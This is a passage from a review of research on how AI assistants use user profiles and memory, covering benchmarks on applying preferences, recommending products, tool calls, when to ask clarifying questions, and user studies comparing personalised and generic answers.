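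Jang and colleagues' results partly support this. With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B was rated 7.1 for both fulfilment and leakage when it received everyday preferences as plain statements. When it had to infer them from past conversations, fulfilment fell to 5.4 and leakage to 3.3. It used both suitable and unsuitable preferences less, as we would expect if its threshold were higher. However, the four models in the main experiment also labelled implied preferences less accurately than stated ones, so bias can't be the only difference.

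The kind of preference also seems to matter. Emojis and nicknames were among the preferences that models most often misapplied on BenchPreS, perhaps because a model can add them to almost any message without changing its content. Acting on a pollen allergy, by contrast, requires the model to connect the allergy with picnics and choose a different place. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with preferences about how an assistant should interact with the user, where the model's default behaviour was hard to override even when the memory held the right preference. The best memory system also failed to confine preferences to the situations they belonged to, so the same test showed both overuse and neglect.

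The evidence so far supports bias as one cause of overuse, mainly for preferences that the prompt states plainly. Neglect seems to result more from models failing to retrieve or understand preferences than from bias. None of these studies measured Jang and colleagues' score for preferences that a model remembers but ignores, which would be a direct test.

This difference makes the bias harder to correct. Jang and colleagues estimated a separate correction for each dataset, but a real profile mixes stated preferences with implied ones. A correction large enough to keep a nickname out of a formal letter could also make the assistant ignore an allergy it had inferred from an old email.

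## Recommending, choosing and acting for the user

Once an assistant has decided which preferences apply, it has to make a choice that fits them. For the client dinner, that means naming one restaurant and perhaps booking the table. The assistant may fail because it doesn't know what the user wants from this choice, or because it knows and still picks the wrong option.

### Finding the criteria and applying them

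*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two answers suited a user, with and without the user's criteria. Its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society each came from a different user, with a list of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

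When Gemini 3 Flash received the criteria, it picked the right answer in 97.8–99.1% of cases, depending on the subject. Without them, the highest score on any subject was 75.9%, also from Gemini. The best dedicated reward model, a type of model developers use to score answers when training other models, reached just under 75%.

The models that scored up to 75.9% had no user profile, so the gap of more than 20 points is not evidence that models fail to work out the criteria from one. These models probably beat chance because some of the criteria describe what anyone would want from an answer. The two answers also differed a little in general quality. Annotators rated the suitable answers 4.9–5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the unsuitable ones 4.3–4.6. A simple classifier using only style could tell them apart up to 65% of the time.

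A further test by Ma and colleagues is better evidence that the criteria are hard to find. When they gave the models a profile of the user's ten most relevant past questions, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to infer a list of likely criteria from the profile and the new question. With this list, accuracy was about the same as without a profile, and often higher, but still far below accuracy with the true criteria.

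The 98–99% figure also makes applying the criteria look easier than it usually is. One answer met the criteria and the other avoided them, and the same model wrote and judged both. Real options tend to meet some criteria and miss others. For example, one restaurant may be quiet but over budget, while another is cheap but loud.

### Why good rating predictions can miss taste

For products, a common test is to predict the star ratings people gave. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, showed that this test depends little on users' tastes. On a sample of 1,000 Amazon purchases, predicting the user's average past rating or the product's average rating was about as accurate as the best methods based on language models, even though neither average takes into account whether that user would like that product.

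Their benchmark, PerRecBench, removes both influences. It groups two to four people who bought the same product at about the same time, so the product's quality is the same for everyone in the group. It then subtracts each person's average rating from their rating of the product. Suppose Anna, who gives 4.8 stars on average, and Ben, who gives 3.2, both give a kettle 4 stars. Anna's relative rating is −0.8 and Ben's is +0.8, so Ben liked the kettle more by his own standards. A model that predicts each person's average is only 0.8 stars off both times, but its predictions don't show which of them liked the kettle more.

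The model has to rank the people in each group by how much they liked the product. The score is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, and random rankings average 0. Across 600 groups, the average scores of 19 language models ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and GPT-4o scored 0.15. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.18 means the model put 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The highest score in any single setting was 0.41 (about 70% of pairs), from GPT-4o mini on groups of two. One published prompting method that was moderately accurate at predicting ratings did worse than chance at ranking people.

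A written summary of each user's tastes raised GPT-4o mini's average from 0.11 to 0.15. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.12, and worked examples didn't help either.

These models date from 2024, and besides the summary, each prompt contained only four of the user's past purchases, selected by keyword search. The low scores may reflect poor selection of purchases as much as poor judgement by the models. Subtracting each user's average rating also doesn't fully remove differences in generosity. Someone who averages 4.9 stars can never rate a product far above that, so a model might gain a little just by ranking harsh raters first. The task also compares several people's views of one product, whereas an assistant has to compare several products for one person.

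### Choosing among products the user considered

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests that choice using logs from a video platform with a built-in shop. Each of its 5,648 cases ends with a purchase within 30 minutes of the user's first search. In between, the user searched at least twice and looked at ten or more products, videos or livestreams. The model receives a search, part of the user's history and about 14 products the user viewed, and has to name the one they bought. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

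The histories go back up to 60 days and contain an average of 187 interactions, 82 with products and 105 with videos and livestreams. Most of these interactions concern something other than the current purchase. The search is either the user's first relevant search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), or their last and most specific, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

The table shows how often two systems put the purchased product first. UniSAR is a conventional shopping model trained on users' purchases.

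| Search | Other products | History | GPT-5.2 | UniSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Viewed by the user | None | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Vague | Viewed by the user | Yes | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Specific | Viewed by the user | None | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Specific | Viewed by the user | Yes | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| Vague | Random | Yes | 95.9% | 81.3% |

In the last row, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 95.9% to 25.6% when the alternatives are products the user seriously considered instead of random ones. The model can rule out random products because they don't fit the search, but the products the user considered all fit. A model that has learned little about the user can therefore score almost perfectly on a shopping benchmark with random alternatives.

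The user's history improved GPT-5.2's score by only 1.8 points with a vague search and 4.0 with a specific one. UniSAR gained 11.8 and 10.9 points respectively, so the history contains useful information. But UniSAR started from a much lower score, and part of its larger gain may only make up for being worse at interpreting the search.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tried several ways of helping language models use the history. Letting the model search the history and product details in several steps raised GPT-5.2's score to 43.3% for specific searches, the best result in the study, but only to 26.2% for vague ones. Replacing the raw history with a list of extracted preferences modestly improved two models' scores but not GPT-5.2's. In a third approach, GPT-4.1 first used the history to rewrite the vague search as a clearer one. This raised the score of GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning from 24.2%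 to 26.9%, the best result for vague searches.

These small gains suggest that extracting the criteria in a separate step isn't enough. The extracted preferences may be incomplete, or the model may have trouble using them to tell similar products apart. In Ma and colleagues' test, the criteria were correct and the two options were very different, so neither problem arose.

No system could score 100% on this test, because a purchase also depends on price, stock and the order in which the platform showed the products. The person who typed "campus ootd" may also not yet have known what they wanted. The specific search came after some browsing, so it already reflected part of the decision.

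Language models did much better at making a shortlist. Even with a vague search, GPT-5.2 included the purchased product in its top five in 78.3% of cases, compared with about 35% for random picks and 59.2% for UniSAR. Showing five options and letting the user choose would therefore serve most of these shoppers well, whereas an assistant that bought its first choice would usually buy a different product from the one the shopper chose.

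### Summaries for positions, records for trades

A system can give a model a user's history as raw records or as a written summary. In *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the better form depends on what the model has to predict. They reconstructed the behaviour of 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. In the 141,445 "belief prediction" cases, a model predicts which outcome an account will end up backing in a given market. In another 1,485,972 cases, it predicts whether the account's next transaction will be a purchase or a sale, and how large.

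The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which had the highest score on each task. The first row is a single baseline that the researchers used for all models.

| History supplied | Outcome the account backs | Buy or sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Recent records | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| Written summary | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Records from other accounts | 71.0% | 68.9% |

On the first task, 10 of the 11 models did better with summaries than with recent records, but 8 of the 11 predicted purchases and sales better with recent records. Recent records also worked better for predicting the size of the next transaction. GPT-5.4's typical error was 9.6 units with recent records and 14.6 with a summary, compared with 31.8 for the baseline.

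A likely reason is that the first task depends on lasting habits, such as a tendency to bet against dramatic events, which a summary can express in one sentence. Whether someone buys or sells next depends on what they hold now and what they did last, which a summary tends to leave out. By the same logic, an assistant could choose a restaurant from a summary of the user's tastes but should reorder groceries from the user's past orders.

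The content of the summary mattered, not just the extra text. A random profile gave worse results than the account's own profile on both tasks, and worse results than no profile on the first. Predictions of transaction size were very inaccurate with a random profile. Using the wrong person's profile, which can happen when a household shares an account, may therefore be worse than using none.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues warn against treating each account as a separate person, because one person may control several accounts and some may be automated. The researchers left out data from 2026 because trading volume rose sharply that January, plausibly due to automated activity. Betting for money is also an unusual kind of choice, and a final position shows what someone did, which may differ from what they believed.

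### Acting through tools

An assistant that acts for the user has to turn preferences into precise instructions for other programs. If a user asks for a hotel near the airport, the booking tool may require a maximum price that the user never mentioned. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can fill such gaps from past interactions in *UserToolBench*. They built ten user profiles from anonymised records of real use, then had language models simulate the users' requests and write the correct sequence of tool calls for each. The correct answers were written with access to the profile, but the models under test saw only the earlier interactions, the request and the available tools.

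The strict score counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference sequence, including the details that depend on the user's preferences. The relaxed score accepts any valid sequence that completes the task as stated.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed | Strict, when the request lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 69.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.5% | 72.6% | 32.3% |
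| Kimi K2.6 | 38.7% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.0% | 64.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 67.7% | 42.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly three quarters of the tasks but matched the user's reference sequence in well under half. The gap is partly due to strict scoring, since there was usually only one reference and another sequence might have suited the user equally well. However, an audit of the failures suggests that few were trivial, as slight departures from the user's preferences accounted for only 0.3–2.1 percentage points and major ones for 28.8–65.5 points.

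A low strict score is a sign of poor tool use as well as poor personalisation. Across seven models, 41–54% of failed answers violated one of the user's constraints, while 82–97% had missing or misordered tool calls, or failed to pass information correctly from one call to the next. An answer could have more than one fault. On average, the nine models in the full test matched the reference in 51.3% of tasks that needed one tool and 25.2% of those that needed several.

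The last column covers requests that left out a necessary detail. The model had to infer the detail if the history revealed it and otherwise ask the user. GPT-5.4 did this best despite the lowest overall score in the table, and Qwen did badly despite being strong on simple tasks, so knowing when to ask seems to be a different skill from using tools.

Models did not reliably do better with more history. GPT-5.4's strict score fell from 52.1% in the first third of each user's interactions to 31.3% in the last third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30.4% to 45.2%. Later requests may be harder, so GPT-5.4's fall doesn't prove that the longer history caused the errors. The scores by third seem to weight the tasks differently from the overall scores, because GPT-5.4 averages 41% across the thirds but 32% overall.

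*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) puts more emphasis on change over time. Each of its 56 users has a chronological series of tasks across several areas of life. An agent must infer the user's preferences, track how they change and sometimes take the initiative. People wrote the profiles and preferences because language models alone produced biased and unreliable ones, but the interaction histories are synthetic.

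### When missing information matters

An assistant should ask only about gaps in its knowledge that could change the choice. Many don't, and an assistant that keeps asking saves the user little work. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines when a gap matters. The assistant should act if one option is acceptable under every possible version of the missing information. It should ask if each version has an acceptable option but no single option is acceptable under all of them. If nothing meets the requirements, a question about preferences can't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest change to the requirements that would make a solution possible.

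In one example, four people choose a flat together from four candidates. The rule is to pick the flat whose lowest ranking from any of the four people is highest.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Flat A wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether person 1 prefers C or A. If they prefer A, A moves up to second place for them and still wins, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. But it does need to ask if it doesn't know whether person 1 prefers A or B. If they prefer B, A becomes their last choice and B wins, because nobody then ranks B below third.

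In the third case, the group wants a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes. The only flat with a short enough commute costs 10,000, and the only one cheap enough is 52 minutes away, so the assistant should suggest raising one of the two limits.

Li, Lin and colleagues generated 4,320 such problems about flats, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. In half of them, the model should act without asking a question. GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 87.3%.

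Most of the errors were needless interventions. GPT-6 Astra went wrong in 14.0% of the cases where it should have acted, but in 0.8% of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. Claude's error rates were 21.7% and 3.8%, and Gemini's were 11.3% and 5.5%. The models usually detected that something was missing but did not always check whether it mattered.

Instructions about the form of the answer also affected the decisions. The researchers compared three versions of the prompt on 2,160 of these problems. The second version specified what the answer had to contain, such as which two options a question should compare. The third also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference.

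| Model | Original prompt | Required content spelled out | Evidence requested as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |

Asking for evidence probably helps because a model that writes down the best option for each possibility can then compare those options to check whether they are the same. Developers could use the same instruction in an assistant. The gains were much larger when scoring also required the question or action itself to be correct. GPT-6 Astra's score on that measure rose from 50.8% with the original prompt to 94.4% with the second version, mainly because the original hadn't made clear what a complete answer should include.

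These problems are far tidier than a user profile because every preference is true and clearly stated, and the missing information is clearly defined for the model. The scores show that leading models can usually determine whether that information matters, but a real assistant must first identify what is missing from a profile whose entries may be wrong or out of date.

### What a question is worth

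The rule of acting only when one option is best in every case ignores how likely each case is and how much a mistake would cost. Decision theory takes both into account. If C(a) is the cost of choosing option a, which depends on the true state of affairs, then the value of a reliable answer is

value of asking = min over a of E[C(a)] − E[min over a of C(a)]

Here E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected cost of the best choice without asking, and the second is the expected cost if the assistant learns the true state before choosing. Asking is worthwhile if the difference exceeds the cost of bothering the user.

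Suppose, using invented numbers, that a spoilt evening with the client loses 100 points and asking the user a question loses 3. The assistant estimates a 70% probability that the user is still vegetarian, based on the old chat and the steak receipt.

| Choice | Cost if still vegetarian | Cost if eating meat again | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Restaurant good at both | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
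| Ask, then pick the better of the two | 3 + 2 | 3 + 0 | 4.4 |

The assistant should skip the question and book the restaurant that does both well. An answer would lower the expected penalty for the meal from 2.6 points to 1.4, and this gain of 1.2 is less than the 3-point penalty for asking. Li, Lin and colleagues' rule, applied strictly, would require a question because neither restaurant is best in both cases.

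The assistant should handle the two home cities differently. Suppose the entries have no dates and the assistant is 90% sure the user now lives in Manchester. No restaurant suits both cities, so a wrong guess loses the full 100 points and guessing loses 10 points on average. Asking loses 3 points, so the assistant should ask. It should guess only if it is more than 97% sure.

The calculation depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. If the assistant is 98% sure of Manchester but such guesses are right only 90% of the time, it will estimate the expected cost of guessing at 2, when it is actually 10, and book without asking. The confidence scores that models attached to inferred attributes did not reliably indicate which ones were correct, so a developer would do better to measure how often such guesses are right.

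An answer can also be useful more than once. If the assistant stores the user's diet and it matters equally for ten meals, knowing it is worth 12 points instead of 1.2, which easily justifies one question. So it makes sense to ask early about lasting facts such as diet, allergies and home city, and less often about passing wishes.

### Questions that help and questions that harm

The calculation so far assumes that the assistant asks a good question and uses the answer well. In *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), models often failed to do this. The researchers took problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning, and paired each one with simulated users who wanted the answer explained in different ways, such as in plain language with reassurance or in technical terms. A model could ask up to five questions before answering, and the user replied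 truthfully without volunteering anything else.

The score compares three answers from the same model: a generic one, one written after asking questions, and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. If A is a rating of how well an answer fits these preferences, then

score = 100 × (A after asking − A generic) / (A with full knowledge − A generic)

For example, if the generic answer is rated 3.0, the answer after asking 3.2 and the fully informed answer 4.0, the score is 20, because asking closed a fifth of the gap. A negative score means the answer after asking suited the user less well than the generic one.

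Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29.0%). Each score is an average over many conversations, so this is not the share of conversations that went badly, and some of the negative scores were so close to zero that they could be due to chance. Even the highest score, 40.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, means that asking closed less than half of the gap. The lowest was −50.4, for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test.

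The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and models that asked more tended to suit the user better (correlation 0.445). But when Li, Bose and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, extra questions improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science. The choice of question evidently matters too, because each extra question was associated with about four times as much improvement in Gemini models as in Claude models.

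Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with generic answers, 61.8% when they knew the user's preferences from the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss came from trying to follow the preferences and one third from having to ask about them. The loss was greatest on the competition mathematics problems, perhaps because the model has to find an unfamiliar solution when a user wants to avoid advanced methods.

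The models date from 2024 and 2025. Language models simulated the users and wrote the scoring criteria. The preferences were about how to explain something. They take more skill to elicit and follow than a fact such as a home city, partly because many users would struggle to say how much technical language they like.

In the restaurant example, suppose the assistant asks about the city but still books the wrong one with probability e, perhaps because an old profile entry overrides the reply. The expected loss from asking is then 3 + 100e, compared with 10 for guessing Manchester, so asking is better only if e is below 7%. Current models should easily achieve that when the user has just stated a plain fact. In Li, Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra then made the correct final choice in 99% of the 540 problems where it first had to ask or propose a change.

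## Testing whether personalisation works for real users

Most tests of personalisation compare a model's output with a reference answer or have a language model score it. Neither method shows whether users would have preferred an answer written without their profile. Several studies from 2026 asked people to judge the answers, and personalised ones did worse than automatic scores had suggested.

### Ratings on behalf of strangers

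After testing how models extract and select attributes, Zhang and colleagues had five models write generic and personalised answers. For the personalised answers, the models received only attributes that most of the three annotators had marked as relevant, so poor selection could not affect the results. The same annotators then compared 80 pairs of answers. For each attribute, they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.

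The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation, but 54.6% of the personalised answers were rated the same as or worse than the generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B wrote slightly worse answers when they personalised.

The five models also acted as judges, and all of them gave higher ratings than people did.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
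|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Llama's rankings of answers matched people's most closely, but its scores also overrated personalisation the most. A developer might use those scores to rank two versions of an assistant, but not to decide whether personalisation helps.

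The correlations are low partly because people disagree with each other. The annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325. If a fourth annotator agreed with each of them to the same degree, that person's ratings would have a correlation with the average of the three of about

0.325 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3] = 0.44

The best LLM judge is therefore not much worse than an additional human stranger. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings did no better, with a correlation of about 0.3.

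Several of the open models, when used as judges, gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a user attribute, such as one that begins "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to people's ratings (0.03 points), and Claude rated answers containing them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to favour mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That estimate comes from only five models, but it is a good reason not to let a model grade its own personalisation.

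A judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Feng and colleagues told their judge to compare each answer with one written without memory. This comparison shows whether a model used a preference, but not whether the user would welcome the result.

The main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' ratings is that three people judged the answers on behalf of strangers. These raters could tell whether an answer fitted a user's attribute, but not whether the user wanted that attribute to affect the answer.

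### Users judging answers to their own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) avoids this problem. Its 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, an embedding search picked nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with these memories and one without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, without being told which one used the memories. This produced 821 usable judgments.

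| Instruction or model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, "where relevant" | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2, "where relevant" | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, "where relevant" | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

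Overall, these results are no more favourable to personalisation than Zhang and colleagues' ratings. When models were given the ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, users rated 61% of the answers with memory as no better than those without. But users chose the answer with memory more often than the one without for Claude and GPT-5.2, so the outcome depends heavily on the model.

The two studies are not directly comparable. In this study, a search program chose the memories, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied attributes that people had approved. Its researchers also generated up to 100 pairs of answers per person and showed each participant the 15 in which memory made the most difference, so ties would probably be more common in ordinary use.

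Users may not prefer an answer that draws on memory, even when the memory is relevant. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory scheduled the main session for noon, the participant's most productive time according to the profile. The participant much preferred the other answer, which suggested a series of work sessions and a final rehearsal but gave no exact times.

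Automatic judges again overrated answers that used memory. Among the 291 pairs with a clear preference, users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with the user in about 58% of these pairs. Always choosing the answer without memory would have matched the user in 55.0%.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict which answer a user would prefer. A language model first proposed criteria that might explain the participants' choices, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions. The reward model compares the two answers on 12 such features and calculates

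P(user prefers memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Each x is a feature and each w is its learned weight. The constant b captures any general preference for or against memory, and σ converts the total into a probability.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people it had not been trained on. Users were about as consistent with their own earlier choices. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of cases where their preference had been strong. Among the quarter of predictions in which the reward model was most confident, 88.8% were correct.

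Part of this success comes from differences between the three assistants. Based on the published shares, a simple rule of using memory with Claude and GPT-5.2 but not with Gemini would have been right about 64% of the time. The two features with the largest weights, the number of headings and the length of the answer, also have nothing to do with memory. The memory features do help, however, since accuracy fell to 67.0% without them. The results are therefore more encouraging for predicting what users want than for current personalisation. The researchers have not yet used the reward model to train an assistant.

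### Does personalisation improve with longer use?

A single comparison could miss benefits that develop over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) looked for such benefits in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people talked about relationships with an assistant that had summaries of their earlier sessions, a profile based on a survey, or no personal information. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not rate the personalised assistants as more useful, competent or appropriate.

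After the first session, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to follow its advice. The assistant with memory had no earlier sessions to use yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. Each person used only one assistant, and the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

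*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 users of an AI diary companion for four months. The companion ran on GPT-4.1 mini and always had a summary of past conversations. In some sessions it could also access some or all of the conversations themselves. This extra memory raised its accuracy on standard recall tests from 19.7% to as much as 70.1%, but average user satisfaction changed by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

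One reason is that memory seldom came up. The user or the companion clearly referred to an earlier conversation only once for every 73 user messages. In 48 sessions where users referred to something from the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the companion's reply showed that it remembered. Satisfaction was not related to how well the companion answered direct questions about the same facts. This is only a correlation from a small sample, but it shows how an average over all sessions can hide a benefit that appears only when memory comes up.

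How a model is personalised matters too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each compared four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which.

| Version | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to this user's | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
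| Generic | 22.0% |
| Generic, with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Putting a profile in the prompt, as most assistants do, made the model less popular than leaving the profile out. This was probably because the model wrote shorter answers when given a profile, since most of the disadvantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues controlled for answer length. Results were similar when some participants also used a 70-billion-parameter model with a profile in its prompt, but larger commercial models may use profiles better.

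Most of the benefit of training came from other people's ratings, and adapting the model to the individual added little. This resembles the finding that matched records from other users provide much of the benefit of the user's own records.

### A test with five conditions

A development team can check its assistant by running the same requests under five conditions: no profile, only the relevant entries, the full profile, the full profile in shuffled order, and another user's profile. The model and all other instructions must stay the same.

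Real users should supply the requests and mark the relevant entries, because outsiders often disagree about relevance. The users should then rate the answers without knowing which condition produced them. The other user's profile should be invented or come from someone who has agreed to share it, and should match the original in length and subject. Shuffled entries should keep their dates, because otherwise shuffling would remove information as well as change the order.

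The profile should be irrelevant to about half of the requests, such as the question about GDP and GNP that Wang and colleagues used. The table shows invented results for 100 requests of each kind, with answers rated from 1 to 10. "Worse" is the share of answers that users rated lower than the answer without a profile.

| Condition | Rating, profile should matter | Worse | Rating, nothing should matter | Worse |
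|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 6.0 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Relevant entries only | 7.4 | 12% | 7.5 | 15% |
| Full profile | 6.8 | 24% | 7.0 | 31% |
| Full profile, shuffled | 6.7 | 25% | 7.0 | 32% |
| Another user's profile | 5.7 | 45% | 6.9 | 34% |

Each comparison tests for a different failure.

| Comparison | Result here | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant entries against no profile | +1.4 | No gain: the model can't use relevant facts, or users don't want it to |
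| Full profile against relevant entries | −0.6 | A loss: distractors or wrong entries affect the answer |
| Shuffled against original order | −0.1 | A change: the answer depends on the order of entries |
| Full profile against another user's | +1.1 | No gain: the benefit is not personal |
| Another user's profile against none | −0.3 | A loss: the model follows entries that don't fit the user |
| Full profile against none, nothing should matter | −0.5 | A loss: over-personalisation |

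In this example, irrelevant and wrong entries remove 0.6 points of a possible 1.4-point gain, so better selection should be the team's priority. The small difference from shuffling the entries could be misleading, because gains on some requests may cancel losses on others. The team should also count how often shuffling changes the recommendation, and compare this with how often the recommendation changes when the assistant answers twice with the entries in the same order.

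When the profile should matter, including all of it raises the average rating by 0.8 points but makes 24% of answers worse. Some of these lower ratings are due to chance. When nothing in the profile is relevant, the "relevant entries only" condition has no entries and so repeats the no-profile condition, yet users rated 15% of the repeated answers lower. The full profile made 31% of answers to these requests worse, about 16 points more than expected from chance. With only 100 requests, the 31% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so detecting smaller differences would require more requests.

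Averages can also hide harm to particular users. *Why Bother Me Again?* scored four models on how well they followed four users' preferences for how an assistant should work with them. Storing notes in a file raised the score for 13 of the 16 user-model pairs but lowered it for the other three.

The overall result depends on how many requests need the profile. If p is their share, the average effect of the full profile in this example is

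0.8p − 0.5(1 − p)

If half of the requests need the profile, using it for every request raises the average rating by 0.15 points. If only one in ten needs it, the average falls by 0.37. The gains and losses cancel out when 38% of requests need the profile. Personal history seems to matter in far fewer requests than that, judging by the diary companion and the messages that Behnam and colleagues collected. Such an assistant should therefore consult the profile only when a request needs it, and the team should weight its test results to match the mix of requests that real users make.

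Tests should also account for answer length. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. If the full profile makes answers longer, a higher rating may have little to do with personalisation.

Asking users about every new version would be slow, so a team might use an LLM judge for routine checks. The team should first test the judge against ratings from its own users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with two separate benchmarks, one for a model that predicts users' ratings and one for a model that imitates users.

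### What synthetic users can show

Synthetic users are invented people whom a language model describes or plays. They are useful when a test needs full control over the facts. A researcher can add an allergy to a profile, change it on a known date and check whether the assistant's answers reflect the change, which would be difficult with real people.

Simulated users also let researchers change one thing at a time. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 74 computer tasks, first in their original wording and then in the words of invented users. The average share of requirements completed fell from 68.9% to 44.1%. Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile was not enough to recover the loss. The experiment shows that different wording can cause failures, but it does not show how satisfied real users would be, because GPT-5.6-terra played the users and gave the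 satisfaction ratings.

Synthetic users can predict which version of a system people will prefer overall. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and its overall scores for the four versions correlated with people's scores at 0.98 or higher.

They are much worse at predicting individual choices. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite version 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. The order of the versions also strongly affected GPT-4o. In its own conversations, it ranked the version listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time, while people showed only a slight bias.

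*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) helps to explain this pattern. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from one real person's attributes, and had them answer 15 questions about attitudes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for people with the same attributes, but at only 0.28 with the answers of the person described. For GPT-5 mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

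A better model could close only part of this gap. The researchers estimate that the attributes explained 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, so even perfect use of them would give a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192). The rest of the variation depends on things the profile doesn't contain. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't reproduce this unexplained variation, because its answers varied only 12% as much.

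Tests with synthetic users can therefore make personalisation look easier than it is. In *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose the better of two answers for each of 200 invented people. The best model, GPT-4.1, made the same choice in 80.0% of cases, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 agreed with real users in only about 58%. The annotators and models judged from the same tidy descriptions, and for the harder questions the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much. Real users' preferences are often less obvious from their profiles.

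*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that the benefit of adding more synthetic users to an assistant's training levelled off, and concludes that synthetic users can't replace tests with real users.

### How current the tested models are

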